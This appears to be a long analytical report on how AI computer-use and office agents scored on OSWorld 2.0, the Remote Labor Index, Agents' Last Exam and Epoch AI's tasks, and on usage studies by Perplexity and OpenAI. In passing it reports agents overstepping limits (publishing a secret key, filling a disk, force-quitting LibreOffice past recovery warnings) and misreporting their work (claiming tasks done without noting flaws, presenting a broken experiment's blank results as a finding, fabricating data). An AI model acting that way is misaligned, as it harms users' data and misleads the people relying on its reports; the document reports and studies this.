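Web agents had a similar problem with inflated scores. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and used people to judge the results. The company Browser Use had reported that its agent scored 89% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent completed 30% of the tasks, about the same as SeeAct, a simpler agent from early 2024. Operator did best, with 61%.

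WebVoyager also used live websites, but only 15 of them, and a simple program that relied on Google searches could complete about half of its tasks. The lower scores on Online-Mind2Web therefore came from a wider range of sites, harder tasks and stricter marking, not just from the unpredictability of the live web.

Agents have improved since then. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the benchmark's 100 tasks on live websites, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Browser Use wrote this test, so the result is not directly comparable with its earlier 30%. The run cost $580.87, or about $7.26 per completed task.

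### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026, OSWorld was so easy that it could not distinguish between the best agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes its replacement, a set of 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as a typical task in the original.

In one workflow, the agent has to submit a reimbursement claim. It must read a PDF guide, find the correct amount in a pile of receipts, and trace orders through an email inbox and a bank account. It also needs personal details that appear only in an earlier expense report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should include. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the user, played by another AI model, before submitting.

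The benchmark has its own copies of 31 websites, such as a bank and a team chat, so the tasks don't break when a real site changes. Each workflow has an average of about 27 checkpoints instead of one pass-or-fail check. Software checks most of these by inspecting files and records, while an AI model's judgement decides 11.5% of the total score. XLANG Lab and collaborators report each agent's full completion (the share of workflows in which it met every checkpoint) and partial score (the average share of checkpoints it met).

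In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the workflows in full. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% in full. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed some workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

The workflows are more realistic than the original tasks, but they are not a sample of what office workers do. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. The researchers had tried interviewing practitioners, which produced good tasks but took too much effort to scale up.

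### How the agents failed

The agents could usually click the right button and write working code, but they had more trouble keeping track of the job. In a purchasing workflow, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was working, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval.

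Some agents guessed when they should have asked. In a visa application, the weaker ones submitted incomplete forms without asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Others noticed a mistake and carried on anyway. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors or repairing them.

A task that is easy for a person may be hard for an agent. On a hotel booking site, for example, a pop-up advertisement kept moving. The agent clicked where a screenshot had shown the close button, but the pop-up had already moved. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. The researchers classed a workflow as easy if the agents' average partial score was above 70% and as hard if it was below 30%.

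These results are for models from spring 2026. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better at accepting new requirements mid-task and at asking questions when the answer matters, two of the weaknesses OSWorld 2.0 exposed.

### Why the two measures diverge

An agent can meet nearly all the checkpoints and still complete few workflows. Suppose each workflow has 27 checkpoints and the agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. Its partial score is then p, and:

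**full completion = p²⁷**

| Chance of meeting each checkpoint | Full completion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 97% | 44% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Raising the partial score from 97% to 99% looks like a small gain, but it takes full completion from 44% to 76%.

Agents pass or fail checkpoints in groups. For example, whether an agent gets the date, supplier and amount right depends on whether it opens the right receipt. If checkpoints were independent, a partial score of 54.8% would mean completing fewer than one workflow in ten million, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed one in five.

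Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, which account for 20.6 of the 54.8 percentage points it earned. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of workflows it did not finish, so on average it met about 43% of the checkpoints in those.

For somebody who delegates a job, the full-completion rate is closer than the partial score to the success rate in the earlier formula for time saved. A reimbursement claim that meets 26 of 27 checkpoints gets a partial score of 96%, but if the failed checkpoint is the amount, the company pays out the wrong sum. Partial completion is still useful if the user can quickly find and correct the fault, but much less so if finding it means going through the receipts again.

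Among the websites that track the results, Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that measure distinguishes them better. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the partial scores might think that the best agents in June could do half of these jobs, and one who sees only the full completion rates might think that they accomplished almost nothing on four-fifths of them.

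### The scores since June

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the model a partial score of 72.6% on an "offline" subset, the workflows that don't need an internet connection. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gave that model a partial score of 89.3% on the offline set of another version, OSWorld 2.1. Neither company gave a full-completion score alongside these figures. The table shows the main results that each company or research group has published, most of them as Steel.dev listed them on 27 November 2026.

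| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August version with modified tasks and marking |
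| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August version, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1, offline set |

The highest published full-completion score is therefore 41.7%, or 32.0% excluding Anthropic's modified test. OpenAI does not seem to have published either measure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November.

The partial scores in different rows are not comparable. Anthropic lists 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.1, about seven points above OpenAI's figure on the August version, and 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, almost six points above Anthropic's earlier figure of 77.9%. The models had not changed, so the higher scores must come from the version of the test or the way Anthropic ran it. Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% is 5.8 points above Fable 5.1's on the same test, but about 11 points above Fable 5.1's earlier score.

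The step limit can also change the ranking. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% when each could take 150 steps, but they were almost equal with 500 steps. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step and Opus 4.7, in that test, could not, so GPT-5.5 could do much more within the shorter limit.

Fable 5.2's full completion rate can be roughly estimated from its partial score of 89.3%. Fable 5.1 met about 62% of the checkpoints, on average, in workflows it did not finish. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, it completes about 72% of workflows. If it now meets 80% of the checkpoints in unfinished workflows, it completes about 47%. Either would be a very large improvement on June, but the range is wide enough that Anthropic ought to publish the actual figure.

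### Time and cost

Neither score accounts for how long an agent takes or how much it costs. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that even agents with reasonable accuracy on the original tasks lost a lot of time by taking inefficient routes. Agents have since become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 workflow, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes. OpenAI's times are based on simulated delays, so real waits might be longer or shorter.

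In June a single attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72. Since it completed only 20.6% of the workflows, each completed one cost about $350. At $50 an hour, 1.6 hours of a person's work costs $80. The Simular agent in the table above costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed workflow. That is less than the person costs, but the agent completes only about two workflows in seven, and someone has to check every result to find out which ones succeeded.

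Higher accuracy also took more tokens (the units of text a model writes). GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 tokens per workflow and completed 13% of the workflows, while Opus 4.8 used six times as many and completed 20.6%. An employer might reasonably prefer the cheaper model if its failures were easy to spot.

### Harmful side effects

A checker mainly tests for the changes the user wanted, so an agent can pass while doing damage elsewhere. For some workflows, XLANG Lab and collaborators added separate checks for such damage. One agent uploaded a software project and published a secret access key with it. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. The disk then filled up.

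Agents also forced their way past obstacles. In about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see. This isn't always harmful, but one agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which on a real computer could have lost the user's unsaved work.

OpenAI has its own safety test for computer use, with tasks chosen to elicit misbehavior from agents. OpenAI reports that the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 9.5%. Adding an automatic reviewer that can refuse risky actions reduced the rate to 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

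The improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its competitors' models and has not published the tasks. If it chose them partly because its older models had misbehaved on them, those models would look worse than they are. The rates also don't apply to everyday work, where few tasks are as likely to prompt misbehavior. Employers need to know the harm per thousand ordinary tasks, which no company seems to have published.

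### "Solved" and "far from solved"

In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* argued that agents were so unreliable, slow and expensive that it was easier to do the work oneself. It cited the 20.6% score on OSWorld 2.0 and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. In September, Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, called computer use "solved".

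Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that the new model could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". It described the accompanying video as seamless but staged. The best full-completion score had about doubled since June, although this was on Anthropic's modified version of the test.

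Steelman Labs was right about the agents it could test in July. Its prediction that larger models and more tokens were "a dead end" has held up poorly so far, since the models that raised the scores in September and November were general-purpose ones of the kind it had dismissed. Its complaint that agents avoid the interface has more support. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 on code, files and APIs, and sometimes damaged a document that it would have had to edit more carefully in the application. But if the document comes out right, it makes no difference to the user whether the agent used the interface.

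The best evidence for "solved" appeared in December, in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The firm, which tests AI models, gave them 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only with clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored 98%, and the firm dropped the tasks as a benchmark because it could not find a fair way to make them harder. Most of the few points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

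Each of these tasks came with a written brief and the files the agent needed. Nobody sent a message partway through to change the budget, and the agent did not have to work out that it should look in last year's expense report. For well-specified office work like this, "solved" fairly describes how well the best models operate the software. For the longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, that description was plainly wrong in June. By November it was much harder to judge, because nobody had published a full-completion score for the newest models.

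Even on the easy tasks, agents were poor judges of their own work. Artificial Analysis counted 400 finished attempts that lost points across all the models it tested, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Most of the errors came from misreading a value on the screen, which leaves a wrong number in a spreadsheet that otherwise looks finished.

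## Tests on paid and everyday work

OSWorld 2.0 checks whether files and records are in the right state, but a client or employer also has to decide whether the work is good enough to accept. Researchers have tested this more directly with freelance projects, experts' past work, a research group's own tasks and everyday requests from blind computer users.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs that professionals have already been paid to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released it in October. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The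 agent gets the client's brief and files, and passes if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

At the release, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The Center for AI Safety does not seem to have published results for newer models.

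Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more per token. If every Fable 5 project had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $600 that the average freelancer earned. The true figure is lower, since most projects finished under the limit.

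One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a client who looked only at that might have accepted the work, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no textures.

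The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened and inspected the files. It adjusted this judge to match the human pass rate on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge had to open the 3D project in the right program and examine the room, which takes the same computer skills that the agents being judged lacked. For now, employers who try to save money by having one agent check another's work will probably find the checks too lenient.

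Projects that took the professionals longer were no harder for the agents, unlike in OSWorld 2.0, where no agent completed the longest workflows. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the models still fail at it, and yet they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't choose which projects to delegate based only on how long they would take a person.

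### Experts' past projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which more than 300 practitioners based on projects they had completed. They include extracting the figures from a company's annual report, laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system is failing. Scripts do most of the marking by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. On many tasks, the agent must also meet a condition to earn any points. For instance, it scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is.

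Like OSWorld 2.0, this test gives both a partial score and the share of tasks that earn full marks, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). GPT-5.5 passed 26.2% of the tasks in June, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. In September OpenAI announced a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra without saying which measure it was. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test, lists 59.3% as the partial score on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the tasks, so comparing 59.3% with GPT-5.5's 26.2% makes progress look much faster than it was.

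| Agent | Tasks passed in full | Partial score | Passed in full, 38 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.7% | 48.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 15.8% |

Sources also differ on the pass rate for the hardest tasks. Clauday gives 2.6% as the average across all agents in June. The October revision of Sun and colleagues' paper puts the average below 1% and gives 2.6%, or one task out of 38, as the best result of any single agent. Opus 5.5 has since passed six of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra four. That is clear progress, but a gap of two tasks is weak evidence of which model is better.

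In late November GPT-6.2 Astra led a newer version of the test with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the newer version has a different set of 122 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the newer set, over eight points more than it scored on the older one. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore leads GPT-6 Astra by about six tasks on the newer set.

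Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The researchers attribute these errors mainly to a lack of professional knowledge. An agent that doesn't know how engineers normally use a simulation program, for example, tends to improvise a script instead.

Better results can also cost much more. By Snorkel AI's estimates, Opus 5.5 cost $1,340 for the whole test, or about $23 for each task it passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 25% of the tasks for $21, or about 55 cents for each task passed. If failures are easy to spot, it could make sense to try the cheaper model first.

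### Epoch AI's own tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI could do its staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to AI, which failed all of them. The group then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help.

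Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would also apply to an employee. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The pass mark is 100%, and Epoch AI would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including these two, met the standard for employees.

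In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It had to limit how many tokens each model could use to answer, and it set the limit so low that the models returned no answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have looked for the cause, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

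This error could ruin the experiment. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it has room to answer. If 22% of its runs are blank and count as wrong, its score falls to 62%. A model that writes longer answers would lose more, so the experiment might rank the better model lower. GPT-6 Astra could write and run the code, but it did not check its work when it got a strange result.

The tasks all come from one organisation, Epoch AI, which also decided what counted as good enough, so other employers might get quite different results. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it had kept the task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. Dropping tasks once a model can do them will keep the average down even as Epoch AI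 automates more of its work.

### Saving time with work that fails

An agent can fail every one of these tests and still save its user time. The earlier formula for delegation assumed that a person who finds a failure does the whole task again. Often they can repair the agent's draft instead. If the task takes h by hand, instructions take s, checking takes v, and a repair takes r, then an agent that succeeds with probability p gives:

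**expected saving = h − s − v − (1 − p) × r**

Suppose a research report takes eight hours to write by hand. Instructing the agent takes 15 minutes, checking its draft takes an hour, and repairing it takes four hours. Even if every draft needs repair (p = 0), the researcher saves 2 hours and 45 minutes. If repairs take seven hours, the researcher loses 15 minutes.

A score of 65% doesn't measure how long the repairs would take. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. A designer can see that at a glance and delete some of it. The flaw in the pilot experiment is harder to find, and fixing it means running the experiment again and rewriting the conclusions.

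Replacing the researcher is much harder than saving them time. The agent would have to do nearly all of their work, including tasks nobody has written down, well enough that no one had to fix the results.

### Blind users at their own computers

A moderately reliable agent may be most valuable to people who can't use the graphical interface themselves. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a computer-using agent that worked with their screen readers. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, or about 7.5 per person per day. The agent ran on GPT-5 and succeeded on 52.5% of the commands.

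The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, and none did better than GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so the best models of late 2026 could probably score well above its 52.5%. The recorded commands would be a useful test of those newer models. GPT-5 sometimes failed because it picked the wrong control on the screen, and other times because it planned poorly, lost track of the user's conditions, or misjudged when to stop.

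The delegation formula shows why an agent with a success rate near 50% can still be worth using. Suppose a task requires pressing a button that a screen reader can't find because the program's accessibility tree leaves it out. A sighted person needs three minutes to do the task by hand, while a blind user has to wait half an hour for help. For both of them, instructing the agent takes one minute, checking its work takes two, and cleaning up after a failure takes two. If the agent fails, they fall back on what they would have done without it.

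| | Sighted user | Blind user who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Time without the agent | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Success rate needed to break even | 100% | 16% |
| Average result at a 52.5% success rate | Loses 2.4 minutes | Saves 11.8 minutes |

These times are invented, and users could probably have done many of the study's tasks themselves, only more slowly. The calculation also leaves out the value of not having to ask a colleague to read a private message. But checking the agent's work may take a blind user much longer. A user who asks the agent to move a picture on a slide may again have to wait half an hour for a sighted person to confirm that it is in the right place. Participants also said in interviews that they needed more from an agent than automation.

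### Why the scores differ, and which tests need a screen

The same model can score very differently on different tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, but it passed only 25.7% of Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index. An OSWorld task has one correct final state. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index leave much more room for mistakes, and judges can still prefer the professional's version even if the agent makes none.

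Results also depend on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 did about equally well on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many freelance projects, many of which depend on visual design. Fable 5's larger budget may explain part of that gap. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served it a weaker variant of Fable 5, which would have lowered the model's score on Agents' Last Exam.

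Most of these tests don't require an agent to operate a computer through its screen. Judges for the Remote Labor Index look only at the finished work, so an agent may build a 3D model by clicking in a program or by writing code. Epoch AI's tasks include a lot of coding and data analysis, which need little clicking.

Graphical software is the intended main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but Sun and colleagues found that agents mostly used typed commands even for those. Opus 5.5 passed 34.3% of the 105 tasks that an agent can attempt without access to a screen, slightly less than its 38.2% on the full set, so the need for a screen does not seem to explain its failures.

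The study of blind users tested computer use most directly, because people asked the agent to operate the applications in front of them. Its 52.5% result is dated, but it might be more useful to a company whose old accounting program has no API or command line than a higher score earned mostly by writing code.

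## Work agents in use in 2026

Many tests of computer use let an agent work by writing code, and the agents that people adopted in 2026 probably do most of their work that way too. Their makers first made them for programmers, then offered much the same software for office work. Perplexity and OpenAI have each published a study of how their customers use these agents. Both studies report striking numbers, but neither measured how much useful work people finished.

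### The agents and how they reach other software

Codex began in April 2025 as a tool that programmers controlled with typed commands. OpenAI released a desktop app in February 2026, and by June Codex had more than five million weekly users, about 20% of them office workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July OpenAI added an agent called ChatGPT Work to ChatGPT on computers, phones and the web, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads*. ChatGPT Work is a modified Codex that connects to email, Slack and other apps, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

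On 21 July, OpenAI said the two products together had ten million users, nearly twice as many as at the start of the month. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, compares this with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. The agents had about 1% as many users.

Anthropic has a similar pair, with Claude Code for programmers and Cowork for office work. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, released an agent called Computer in February 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that in early 2026 ordinary people began letting such agents manage their calendars, edit their files and control their browsers. The reporter's agents filled out expense reports, booked hair appointments and reported packages stolen from the lobby.

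None of these companies seems to have published how much of the work goes through a graphical interface. For Codex, the closest figure is from a week in June, when *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that it used at least one external tool in 60.3% of turns. A turn is one request and everything the agent does in response. That figure doesn't separate mouse clicks from typed commands. In the sessions Perplexity studied, its agent used a connector 7.9% of the time. The rest of the work went through code, files and a browser, in unknown proportions.

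Agents probably do most of their work through code and files. Software development is still the main use of Codex, and even on OSWorld 2.0, which is meant to test computer use, GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code, files and APIs. Any productivity gains from these products are therefore evidence that agents in general are useful, but only weak evidence that operating a screen saves time.

### Perplexity's 10,000 pairs

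*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 10,000 pairs of sessions from 27 February to 27 May 2026. In each pair, the same person sent almost the same opening request to two Perplexity products: Search, which finds information and answers questions, and Computer, which carries out tasks. Comparing all the sessions of each product would be misleading, because people tend to send easy questions to a chatbot and hard jobs to an agent.

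To qualify, the two requests needed a "cosine similarity" above 0.99. This measure compares the texts as long lists of numbers, and identical texts score 1. The agent's session also had to include an action such as running code, writing a file or using a browser, according to thedailypac's *A New Study from Harvard and Perplexity* (2026).

| | Search assistant | Agent | Where the figure comes from |
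|---|---|---|---|
| Average machine time per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes | Logs |
| Median machine time per session | 14 seconds | 9 minutes | Logs |
| Sessions that paused to ask the user something | 0.8% | 38% | Logs |
| Requests followed by clear dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% | The user's next message |
| Average time to finish the task | 269 minutes | 36 minutes | Estimates |

The agent worked alone for much longer than the search assistant, and users stopped it about as rarely (3.7% of sessions against 3.4%). This is good evidence of autonomy, though an agent may also run for a long time because it is slow.

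The most quoted result, the 87% time saving, is an estimate. Yang's blog post *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, which has the same title as the paper, explains the calculation. The researchers divided the agent's actions into "searching", which the search assistant could also do, and "doing". They assumed how long an experienced person would need for each "doing" action and added up the times. For example, a task with twelve such actions at 20 minutes each counts as four hours of manual work.

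This method may overstate the time that inefficient agents save. An agent that needs twelve actions for a job that a person could do in six would double the estimate of the person's time, unless the researchers removed the unnecessary actions. As a check, they asked a language model to estimate the manual time directly from the requests, which gave a saving of 84%. They also interviewed 25 users, who reported working 5 to 300 times as fast, a range too wide to be of much use.

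The agent's 36 minutes appear to consist of 26 minutes of machine time and 10 minutes that the researchers assumed a person would spend on instructions and checking. Ten minutes is short for checking work that would take a person four and a half hours. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval tests took 27% as long to review a draft as to do the task themselves. At that rate, checking would take 73 minutes, the whole task would take 99 minutes, and the saving would be 63%. But if users did something else while the agent ran, they would save more than 63% of their own time.

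The researchers also estimated that the agent cut costs by 94%, based on average US wages for each kind of work. The agent cost $4 to $10 per task to run, far less than a professional's pay for several hours. Yang reports that the time saving would disappear only if the assumed manual times were about seven times too high, or if a person had to spend four hours checking instead of ten minutes. So the agent very probably saved time on tasks that people would otherwise have done by hand.

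The study can't show how many tasks those were, because nobody observed what users did after they left Perplexity. Suppose someone asks both products to compare five solar panel suppliers. The search assistant writes three paragraphs, and the agent produces a spreadsheet and a slide deck. The study would add the hours needed to make the spreadsheet and slides by hand to the search assistant's total, even if the user wanted only the three paragraphs.

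Matching also can't rule out that people sent the agent requests the search assistant had just handled badly, which would make the agent look better. The pairs cover only jobs that somebody thought worth sending to both products. Most users in the sample were early adopters, and Yang advises reading the time and cost figures as "approximate orders of magnitude".

PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competing product. It also criticises how the study measures quality. A user who accepts a polished report with a wrong figure counts as satisfied, so the lower rate of dissatisfaction doesn't show that the agent made fewer mistakes.

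Yang considers the wider scope of people's work more important than the time saved. To measure scope, the researchers compared different tasks by the same users. Of the requests to the agent, 59% fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of those to the search assistant. The agent requests also included a kind of work that the user had never asked the search assistant about in 23% of cases. Some of these tasks may be very valuable, but someone who would never have spent four hours on a task doesn't save four hours when an agent does it. People are also worse at checking work outside their own field, so a marketing manager may not notice that an agent has chosen the wrong statistical test.

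### OpenAI's Codex study

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. It grew fastest among people who were not software developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that since August 2025 the number of non-developers using Codex had multiplied by 137 on individual accounts and by 189 in organisations. Both numbers started close to zero, so the multiples make the growth look more impressive than it was. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% in organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI.

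The study also found that 2.1% of individual Codex users in December 2025 made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. (The paper's summary gives a nearly tenfold rise "since the start of the year", presumably from January.) A language model estimated the times from the requests of a 0.1% sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data.

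This share can rise even if requests don't get any harder, because people who make more requests are more likely to include a big one. Suppose 1% of requests are for eight-hour tasks. Someone who makes ten requests a month has a 10% chance of including one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Users would have had to make about 14 times as many requests for this to explain the whole rise from 2.1% to 25.6%. That seems unlikely, so people probably did become more ambitious.

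The study counted a request to build an entire accounting system as a task of more than eight hours, even if the agent produced something useless. It did not measure how often these large tasks succeeded or how long people spent checking the results.

Johnston and colleagues also report "output" in tokens. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These increases don't show how much more work the employees finished. An agent that tries five wrong approaches before finding the right one writes more tokens than one that gets it right immediately, and a failed attempt can use as many as a successful one. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* more reasonably calls tokens a "proxy for depth of use".

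OpenAI's staff ran the agents for a median of 2.5 hours on 11 June, and 28.6% of them ran five or more at once at some point that week. Outside the company, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran two at once. The study presents OpenAI as a preview of how other workplaces may look when access is cheap, training is good and managers are keen. It could be, but OpenAI's employees build the product and have unusual jobs. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of the academics among them were paid contractors for the company.

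### Independent trials, retention and abandoned projects

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, who were not selling an agent, also found that agents were fast. Their October 2025 paper, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, according to PPC Land. The agents worked 88.3% to 96.6% faster than the average person and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. They also did worse work, and the paper describes them fabricating data and misusing tools.

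The workers could use AI themselves. Those who used it for steps in their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed it whole tasks became 17.7% slower, including the time they spent checking its work. The study was small and used agents from 2025. Still, the workers who delegated most lost time even though the agents' speed was close to Perplexity's estimate.

Randomised trials of agents are scarce. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews trials of related tools, including coding assistants and software that writes doctors' notes. In early 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of AI for programming. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

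That result is now out of date because the tools have improved greatly. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. This suggests they found the newer tools useful, although the developers in the first trial had also thought AI was helping them. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust users' own estimates, including those in Perplexity's interviews.

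*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a much larger experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. In August 2024, Alibaba gave some of these workers, chosen at random, an agent that could handle certain chats under their supervision while they answered the rest themselves. A customer's chat is much closer to finished work than a token is. But the trial lasted only 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the next day, which ruled out a longer comparison. Answering chats is also a narrower job than the office work that Codex and Cowork are meant to do.

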